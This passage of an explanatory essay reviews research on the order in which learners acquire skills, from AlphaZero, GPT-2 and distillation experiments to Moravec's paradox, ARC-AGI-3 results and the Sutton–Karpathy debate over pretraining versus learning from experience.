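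Probing can't show whether the network uses a concept. So the team also tried using a few broad concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win, and tracked how much weight each concept had in the prediction.

| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| about 16,000 | Material (the value of the pieces each side has left) begins to affect the estimate |
| about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to affect it |
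| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves replace nearly random ones |
| about 128,000 | The value of each type of piece settles close to the conventional figure |

The probing results were very similar in a second training run. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between checkpoints before he saw the measurements. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it handled material better, and that the version at 64,000 steps was better at king safety.

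Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces early. When two players move almost at random, the one with more pieces probably wins more often, so material would be the easiest thing to learn first in any case. The order of learning therefore doesn't show that king safety depends on material. McGrath and colleagues did not train a version that was unable to learn about material, which would have tested this.

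The finished network contains better evidence of components. Information about threats was easier to read in the early layers than in the later ones, which suggests that the network uses this information in intermediate calculations and then discards it. This evidence is only correlational, because the team did not remove the information to see what would fail without it.

AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves as it learned, while human players widened theirs over the centuries. In the few surviving games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equally likely moves. By that measure, human play went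 from 1.3 to 3.7, while AlphaZero went from 20 to about seven or eight. The final numbers are not directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training deliberately adds some random moves, but the trends are clearly opposite.

Separate runs of AlphaZero also learned to favour different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, an old opening, two of four runs gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave a different reply probabilities of 89% and 86%. The two replies are about equally good, though people long thought the Berlin slightly worse. So a learner can become extremely good at chess without repeating the history of human openings, and which of two good moves it adopts can depend on chance.

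### Children and language models

Children learn many features of language in a fairly regular order. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) tested whether language models follow the same order. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on the same Wikipedia articles, starting each from different random settings.

Every 100 training steps, the researchers gave each model 96 tests made of sentence pairs, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers defined a skill's acquisition time as the number of steps a model took to reach 90% of its own final accuracy. They ranked the skills by acquisition time and compared the rankings between models. A rank correlation of 1 means two models learned the skills in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.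 For the 64 skills that all the models learned to better than chance, the average correlation was 0.74.

The models learned skills at the same time rather than one by one. Accuracy began to rise within the first 300 steps in 95% of the tests, including those for skills that the models acquired late. The order in which a learner acquires skills can therefore reflect when it finishes learning each one rather than when it starts.

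Evanson and colleagues compared the models with children using an earlier study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to nearly six years. That study recorded the children's speech at home and divided their grammar into three stages. The team chose one skill from each stage: simple sentences, then questions with words such as "what", then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". Of the 48 models, 46 learned the matching skills in the children's order, whereas a random order would match one time in six.

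This result is less impressive than it looks because the 48 models were trained on the same articles, so they are not fully independent. Simple sentences are also more common than relative clauses, and the paper acknowledges that this difference in frequency could explain the order.

The models may not have reached the third stage. In the tests, they had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Matching the verb to the nearest noun, "lady", gives the right answer in "the cat of the lady is hungry" but the wrong one in "the cats of the lady are hungry". On relative clauses where this shortcut fails, the models did no better than chance. A larger GPT-2 trained on over 200 times as much text scored above 75% on such sentences, so the failure is not inherent to this kind of model.

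### Models trained on different text

If the order in which models acquire skills came only from the particular texts they were trained on, models trained on different data should acquire them in different orders. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and different training data. It used 91 small tasks, 38 of which chain simpler ones. For example, one task is to turn "run" into "running", another is to put a word in capitals, and a task that chains the two is to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

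Liu and colleagues recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. The order in which models reached this threshold had an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, and the lowest was 0.64. Models generally learned to copy text first, then to make simple changes to words, then to translate, and later to do arithmetic with several steps. They also cite a 2025 paper by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, which found that models learn patterns in short runs of words before patterns in longer ones.

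Much of this agreement depends on the fixed 80% mark. When the team instead measured when each model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the correlations fell substantially. A fixed mark is a reasonable choice because a weak model can reach most of its own best score early and still perform poorly, but it also makes hard tasks come last for almost any learner. And although the models were trained on different collections of text, people wrote most of it, so the same things were probably common in all of them.

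In 54 of 76 cases, a chained task appeared no earlier than any of its parts. Arithmetic alone makes this likely. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes 80% on each part before it passes 80% on the chain. More surprisingly, the chained task came before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three. In these cases, either the model had another way of doing the chained task, or the separate test of the part failed to detect an ability the model already had.

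### Adding a skill to the training

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) tests whether one skill depends on another by changing a model's training data. In the paper, skill A leads to skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone.

One test used short puzzles such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y", in which each letter stands for 0 or 1 and every letter after the first is defined by another letter. Finding the third letter takes three steps of reasoning. A model that practised finding all three letters learned to find the third in 35.9% fewer training steps than a model that practised only the third. In another test, a model learned to write Spanish questions while also practising Spanish and writing English questions. Its error on Spanish questions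 was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on Spanish questions, although it saw a quarter as many Spanish questions.

These earlier skills helped in the puzzles but were not necessary, since the model trained only on the third letter also learned to find it. Both models had already had ordinary pretraining, so they may have started with some of the components.

Many groups of skills showed no useful order. When Chen and colleagues divided a collection of instructions by type, 97% of the possible links between types were present, meaning that nearly every type helped with learning every other. Only 4% of the possible links were present among legal texts divided by source.

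Adding a training stage can also help even when that stage is not part of the order in which learners usually acquire skills. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports training a model on formal logic before any ordinary text. After about 100 billion tokens of text, the model averaged 87.4% on 17 simple tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model that had skipped the logic. A model first trained on algorithmic material instead averaged 76.8%, so not every added early stage helps.

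### Withholding a skill

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger case of one skill blocking another. The researchers trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. A person adding on paper starts with the units and carries to the left. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even when the researchers had them output the answer backwards, with the units first.

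The likely reason is that the thousands digit is easier to guess. If one of the numbers is in the nine hundreds, the total is probably large. Knowing only the units digit of one number doesn't help predict any digit of the answer. If one number ends in 3 and the other could end in anything, their sum is equally likely to end in any digit. But if the learner knows that the units did not produce a carry, the sum must end in 3 to 9. On this account, the network learns something about carrying from the higher digits, which then makes the lower digits learnable. As with staircase functions, learning each step helps gradient training learn the next.

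The team tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Most of the lower digits stayed near chance even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random digits themselves might have interfered with learning, so the team also ran a test that kept the correct thousands digit but did not train the network to predict it. The network still failed to learn the other three digits.

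The thousands digit was therefore a stepping stone to the units digit in this search, although the units digit of a sum doesn't depend on it. A schoolchild can learn the units digit first. Not all networks need the stepping stone either, because Chen and colleagues' model learned the units digit without practising the others, though it took fewer steps when it practised the tens digit too. Their model added only two numbers and had already been pretrained, and either could explain the difference.

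Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld training on the skill itself rather than on an earlier one. They trained models to predict the next move in chess games, except when that move was a reply to check, a threat to the king that a player must deal with immediately. The models could still see those replies as part of the games.

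One such model gave about 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But when only legal replies were counted, its top choice matched the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% expected by chance. It had learned most of what makes a good reply from the rest of the game. It also kept getting better at predicting moves in other positions, even though it often ignored check, which a chess teacher would explain in the first lesson.

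When the researchers restored the missing credit, the models that had trained longest reached the required level with less than 1% of the data that a new model needs, or 3 to 7.5% counting the short warm-up needed to restart training. A control shows that the partly trained models had already acquired components of the skill and were not just faster at learning everything. For this control, the researchers made a second rule by scrambling the labels of the correct replies in a fixed way. New models found the two rules equally hard, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one.

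### Learning from an unfinished teacher

In distillation, developers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and has no access to the teacher's internal workings. This makes distillation a direct test of whether the finished teacher's outputs are enough or the student also needs something from the teacher's earlier stages.

*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a parity problem with 100 inputs, six of which were in the hidden product. There are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student had 100. A wide network learns this task faster because its many units can, in effect, search for the right inputs in parallel.

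The teacher trained for 20 million steps. Its accuracy hardly moved for most of the first half, then rose sharply. The researchers saved checkpoints at the start, middle and end of the rise, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Each student learned from one of these checkpoints for a million steps and then from the finished teacher. Only the student that started with the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy.

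The teacher was still learning the rule at that checkpoint, so its answers were less accurate than the finished teacher's, but they were slightly correlated with each of the six inputs that mattered. The student could therefore find those inputs by checking each of the 100 separately. The finished teacher's answers don't help with this, because the correct product is uncorrelated with any single input. The researchers call the checkpoint's help an "implicit curriculum" because nobody designed the easier task.

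They also proved a version of this result for a simplified form of training. If *k* of the *d* inputs matter, and *k* and the required accuracy stay fixed, the number of examples needed grows roughly as *d*² with one suitable intermediate checkpoint, but at least as fast as *d*^(*k*−1) with only a nearly perfect finished teacher. When six inputs matter, doubling *d* multiplies *d*² by 4 and *d*^(*k*−1) by 32. The teacher has to be nearly perfect because any remaining errors could reveal the same clue.

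The student could not learn the task from the finished teacher's answers alone in the training time it had. It did not need to repeat the teacher's whole history, because a single well-chosen checkpoint replaced about ten million steps of search. Other ways of solving the task don't require the checkpoint. The teacher itself learned from correct answers alone, ordinary algebra can solve the task without a teacher, and anyone with the teacher's file can copy it. The result applies to a small network that learns by gradient training and is given only the teacher's outputs.

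The benefit was smaller for real text, which, unlike parity, gives a learner many partial clues. Panigrahi and colleagues trained networks to fill in missing words, first in an artificial language and then in Wikipedia and books. In both cases, students that learned from a series of the teacher's checkpoints became more accurate than students that learned only from the finished teacher, though the latter learned too. In the artificial language, the best intermediate checkpoint was the one at which the teacher relied most on nearby words, before it had learned to use longer passages. The networks were small. Developers often use distillation to train a student on long passages written by a teacher, but the researchers did not test this.

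In later work, too, the most capable teacher isn't always the best one. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small language models, found that a 14-billion-parameter model did better after pretraining with a weaker teacher than with a much stronger one, though the stronger teacher was more useful in later training. Both teachers were finished models, so the result supports choosing a teacher that suits the student, but not following one teacher's path through training. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) describes the choice of teacher as a trade-off between how well the teacher generalises and how far ahead of the student it is.

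Most human writing resembles the finished teacher's answers, but textbooks, worked examples and beginners' questions may give a model some of the help the student got from the middle checkpoint. The parity experiment is a reason to keep such material in the training data, though it can't show how much a language model would lose without it.

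## AI systems that learned language and mathematics before movement

Language models were solving research problems in mathematics while many robots still had trouble climbing stairs. In animals, movement evolved before language and mathematics, and several researchers had expected machines to develop these abilities in the same order.

### The prediction that animal skills come first

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. The embodied version compares a robot or a simulated body with a living animal. An artificial beaver would pass if nobody could tell its dam-building from a real beaver's. In 2022, no system was close to passing.

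They suggested building AI systems to match worms, then flies, fish, rodents and primates, with each stage building on the last. Like Zador in his earlier paper, they expected this to be most of the work of building general AI. In support, they quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick" that works only because it rests on much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of sensing and moving. Moravec's claim goes further than Brooks's argument from timing, because it implies that the older skills are part of reasoning.

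Zador and colleagues hoped to reuse evolution's work by borrowing principles from animal brains to speed up the search for intelligent behaviour, so they differed from the builders of language models mainly over where to start.

Sutton took a similar view in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel. He thought understanding a squirrel would take us "almost all the way" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface". That could be true even if AI developers don't have to start by building squirrel-level intelligence. Someone who understood yeast might understand most of why bread rises, but people baked good bread for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was.

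### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol has no body and never learned to move one. In July 2026 OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks.

Sutton had already told Patel that he thought mathematics was a special case because working out the consequences of assumptions is like ordinary planning. By contrast, he argued, a learner can find out how the physical world behaves only by acting in it and seeing what happens.

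ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, is a better test of that kind of learning. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human standard for a level is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. The human standard comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and beating it earns nothing extra. A model can therefore score below 100% without failing any level. If it took 26% more actions than the human standard, it would score about 63%.

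| Model | Date (2026) | What the model keeps between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every leading model tested at launch | March | official setup | below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | official setup, which discards its reasoning after each move | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | its reasoning, with a summary of older material | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | official setup | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
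| GPT-6 Astra | September | its reasoning, with a summary of older material | 99.9% |

Both scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry written notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from earlier moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long games so the model can reuse earlier work.

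The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the other harness. At the setting that produced 99.9%, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness. Switching from the Standard harness to the other therefore raised the score by about 36 to 45 percentage points at the same effort setting.

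Memory had also made a difference in July, when OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general settings that any customer can use fair, but not software built for the benchmark. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the other score is probably better evidence of what Astra can do, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

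ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It represented each unfamiliar game as a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Astra learned cause and effect without a body, at least in these games, although Zador and colleagues had attributed language models' trouble with causal reasoning to their lack of real-world experience.

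The games may have been more familiar to the models than they look. Developers knew the format by the time they finished the later models, and they could have trained on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check with a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5, another Anthropic model, on that set, although ARC Prize put models of Fable 5's class about ten points behind Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to its score.

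ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out most of what makes a squirrel's life difficult. Its games are two-dimensional and turn-based, whereas a squirrel in mid-air has to react immediately.

### Moravec's paradox

In the late 1980s, Moravec and other computer scientists noted that computers could do well on intelligence tests yet lacked a small child's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives the recent example of language models that can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

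Moravec's observation is hard to reconcile with his remark about the "new trick". If reasoning works only with the support of sensorimotor knowledge, machines should not have been able to reason before they had that knowledge. One can reasonably argue that playing chess is too narrow a skill to count as reasoning, but that argument is much less convincing for a model that proves theorems and works out the rules of new games.

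In late 2025, robots' physical skills still lagged behind AI's abstract abilities. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, wrote that robots could not match a toddler's dexterity, especially in handling objects, and that the gap between abstract AI and physical skill was widening. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports warnings that humanoid robots could do backflips but often struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

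Variety and contact with objects may be harder for robots than movement itself. A robot can practise the same backflip on the same flat floor thousands of times, but staircases differ, and a glass may be wet, full or close to the edge of a table. A backflip is a movement too, so the paradox can't simply be that thinking is easy and moving is hard.

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of household challenges to expose these weaknesses. One was to fry an egg and put it on a plate. *The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) describes others involving doors, keys and a greasy pan. Holson chose tasks he thought would be too hard for robots that had simple grippers and cameras but no sense of touch. He told Scientific American that robots did almost all of them within three months, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what such machines could do. Physical Intelligence's robots had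 no force sensors.

These were demonstrations, and some took shortcuts. Koetsier mentions in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports* that a wooden block stood in for dog mess. Doing a task in a test is also easier than doing it every day in a stranger's kitchen. The paradox still describes the gap between mathematics and housework, but calling housework "impossible for machines" would overstate how fixed that gap is.

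### Old skills or unrecorded skills?

The age of a skill does not fully explain how hard it is to build. The usual explanation of the paradox, following Brooks's reasoning, is that sensing and movement are so old that they feel effortless to us but depend on a great deal of hidden machinery. This implies that the oldest skills should be the hardest to build. But animals could see long before any had hands, and computers could recognise objects in photographs years before robots could handle those objects well.

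Another explanation is that people have recorded some skills much better than others. The internet holds a vast amount of text and billions of pictures, but people don't write down how hard each finger presses when they turn a key. Developers can start training a language model on existing text, but to train a robot to open a lock, they first have to collect much of the data, often by having people guide robots through the task.

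As recordings of people and robots doing chores accumulate, robots should improve quickly if the obstacle is missing records, but only a little if it is evolutionary age. The speed at which robots completed Holson's challenges gives some support to the missing-records explanation, but doesn't settle the matter, because the challenges cover only a small part of what a toddler can do, and hardware limits robots too.

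### Robots that start from language

Many developers now build a robot's controller by taking a model pretrained on text and images and training it further on examples of movement. The result, called a vision-language-action model, takes in a camera picture and an instruction and produces an action.

Odds Arena's *Why Robots Are Ditching Language-First Models for World Action Models* describes an early example, in which a robot followed an instruction to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. The robot did not need to practise with that picture because it had inherited a connection between the name and the face. A robot that had learned only by moving cans could not have followed the instruction.

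According to the same article, a researcher named Fan argues that these models use most of their adjustable numbers for language and encode much more about nouns than about physics and verbs. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Position* that video contains important information about the physical world that is hard to put into words. Some developers have therefore begun training robot models to predict what happens next in a video.

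Language has been a useful starting point for robots, but it supplies little of the physical skill. A foal works out how to use its body soon after birth. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, MIT researcher Vincent Sitzmann describes a similar ability in robots, where a pretrained AI is loaded onto an unfamiliar robot and works out its new body, as a "decades-out goal".

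### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

In October 2025 Karpathy replied to Sutton in *Animals vs Ghosts*, arguing that pretraining addresses what he calls the cold start problem. This problem kept the Minecraft agent that began with random settings from ever collecting wood. A newborn zebra avoids it because evolution has already prepared its brain. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can give a network a usable starting point by training it on many internet documents, which is why Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution".

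In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview by Patel, Karpathy recalls working at OpenAI on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agent stumbled around pressing keys and received rewards too rarely to learn. Karpathy concluded that the project came far too early and that developers needed a language model first.

Developers now build such agents on language models. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026 for work that includes filling in forms and moving through software. On one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks, the model's error rate was 16.7%, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor. The company reported these figures itself, but the change since Karpathy's early project is clear. Looking at a screen and moving a mouse is a simple kind of perception and movement, and these agents could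 learn it because they had learned language first.

In the Karpathy interview, Patel objected to comparing pretraining with evolution because a genome has too little room for much knowledge, so evolution seems mostly to have found a way of learning. Karpathy answered that during pretraining a model picks up facts and also develops general methods for solving problems, which he calls its "cognitive core". He thinks the facts may even hold models back, and would like to remove many of them and keep the core. That would bring pretraining closer to what a genome does, but it would first require a way to separate the facts from the core.

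### Does imitation give a model anything true to learn?

Sutton rejects the idea that pretraining is a good starting point because, as he told Patel, imitation supplies neither a goal nor ground truth, meaning facts the learner can check its predictions against. A baker who predicts that her loaf will rise can open the oven and check, but a model in pretraining is scored only on how well it predicts what somebody wrote next. If most writers were wrong about how yeast works, the model would score best by repeating their mistake.

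Sutton also distinguishes predicting the next word from predicting what the world will do. The next word is the model's own action, and the model doesn't learn from what happens after it says something in a conversation. He argues that without a goal, no answer is better than another, so there is nothing for the model to have prior knowledge about.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel accepts that pretraining teaches a model what a person would probably say, but he thinks it is more useful to ask whether this helps the model learn from ground truth afterwards. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and to write working programs, tasks in which a proof or program is either correct or not. They could not have started that training with a random network because of the cold start problem.

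This is a good answer for tasks that a computer can check. Sutton had already conceded that a model can have a goal in mathematics, so the disagreement is mainly about other tasks. ARC-AGI-3 falls between these two kinds of task. Its games respond to the player's actions, and a model that finishes them in fewer moves than most people must be predicting the effects of its moves fairly well. Sutton could still attribute that ability to reinforcement learning rather than imitation. We can't tell from the results which is responsible, because the leading models were trained with both.

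Patel also argues that imitation is reinforcement learning with very short episodes, since the model guesses a word and is rewarded for a good guess. Patel overlooks Turing's point that rewards carry little information. A model that imitates gets more information because it sees the right word.

Sutton also argues from the history of AI, in which researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, become attached to that approach, and then lost to simpler methods that learn from experience and use more computing. His example is AlphaZero. Karpathy considers Go too simple and closed to stand for the real world, and calls it a harder version of noughts and crosses. Patel points out that AlphaGo, which started with human games, was also superhuman. He compares human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but may have been the only practical way to reach better sources of energy.

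Sutton and Patel could both be right. A method that learns entirely from experience might eventually beat every system that began with human text, and people might still need those systems to build it. Patel himself expects the successors of language models to follow Sutton's vision.

### Learning during use

Sutton's criticism applies more strongly to what happens after training. A squirrel keeps learning throughout its life, but developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before releasing it. After that, the model can learn new things only by keeping them in the text it is working on.

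This temporary memory can hold a lot of detail. Patel estimated that the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion adjustable numbers had about 0.07 bits of storage for each token it read in pretraining, while its working memory used about 320 kilobytes for each token of current text, some 35 million times more. These figures measure storage rather than useful knowledge, but they fit Karpathy's description of pretraining as a "hazy recollection" and of the current text as working memory.

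Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much that memory matters. Astra kept what it learned about a game in its notes and preserved reasoning, and its network did not change. Developers can save notes for later use, which Karpathy counts as a form of learning. But notes may not be enough for skills that are hard to describe, such as riding a bicycle.

Sutton doubts that anyone can prepare a system for everything, because the world is too big. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what particular clients want, which her schooling could not have covered. Patel agrees that language models lack this ability, and he says researchers have told him that the obvious remedy, training the model on all the data it receives during use, works badly. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's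 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Sutton doesn't want every machine to start from nothing, either, but he wants to copy a machine that learned from its own experience. He told Patel that each child has to learn about the world afresh, whereas a digital learner could do it once and then be copied. He thought this would save much more than learning from people.

### Did the machines skip the stages or inherit their results?

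GPT-6 Astra learned language without first learning to crawl, climb or catch prey, so in that sense its builders skipped the animal stages. But the people who wrote its training text had bodies, and brains inherited from a long line of animals that moved.

Patel put a similar case to Sutton, using the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, including making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely. A young hunter could not work all of this out alone. She copies her elders, who inherited the results of their community's many generations of trial and error, so she does not have to repeat those trials. Sutton agreed with this account, though he considered such learning a small addition to what people share with other animals.

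A language model inherits only the account, whereas the young hunter also has hands and eyes. But even ordinary sentences contain a good deal of knowledge about bodies and objects. If, in a story, a cup is near the edge of a table and a large dog wags its tail beside it, a model that has learned something about tails and falling cups will predict the next sentence better. According to The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, the most surprising result of training models to predict text is that they show human-like understanding without having observed the world as people do.

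Text leaves out a great deal. Researchers at Meta and New York University call it a lossy compression of reality, The Decoder reports, and compare language models to people who describe shadows on a wall without having seen the objects that cast them. Consistent with this, the models are very good at mathematics and programming, where people write down most of what matters, but text alone gives them little help with opening a stiff lock.

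That pattern is evidence for inheritance over the idea that reasoning was always easy. It is not conclusive, because computers can also check proofs and programs with little computation, which makes reinforcement learning work better for those than for physical tasks in a kitchen. A more direct test would remove descriptions of objects, space and movement from a model's training text and see whether its mathematics got worse. If it did, knowledge that animals first gained by moving could be a component of reasoning even in a system that never moved.

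AI systems can inherit the results of evolution through recorded speech as well as writing. In October 2026, Block announced a speech model called Dessa. PYMNTS reports that Block trained it only on recorded conversation, without text. The company says the model detects sarcasm and laughs mid-sentence. If so, its training is closer to how children first encounter language, but all the recorded speech still came from people with bodies.

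### What remains of the counterargument

Language models learned to do advanced mathematics, and then did well in games that require exploration, without first matching the movements of a worm, a fish or a mouse. AI developers therefore do not have to reproduce abilities in the order in which animals evolved them. Someone could maintain that they do only by denying that any of this is intelligent behaviour, and the claim would then no longer predict anything about what machines can do.

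Language models can't be evidence against the narrower claim that somebody had to go through the earlier stages before there was any human record to learn from, because they all use that record. They also don't show what would happen if someone tried to build a machine that invents language without human examples. AlphaZero learned to play board games without human examples, but those games are small and exactly defined, and people had given it the rules.

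Zador and colleagues expected animal skills to be the larger part of the work of building general AI and to come first. Language came first instead, but they may still be right about the amount of work, since a robot as capable as a squirrel may take longer to build than a machine that can prove theorems.
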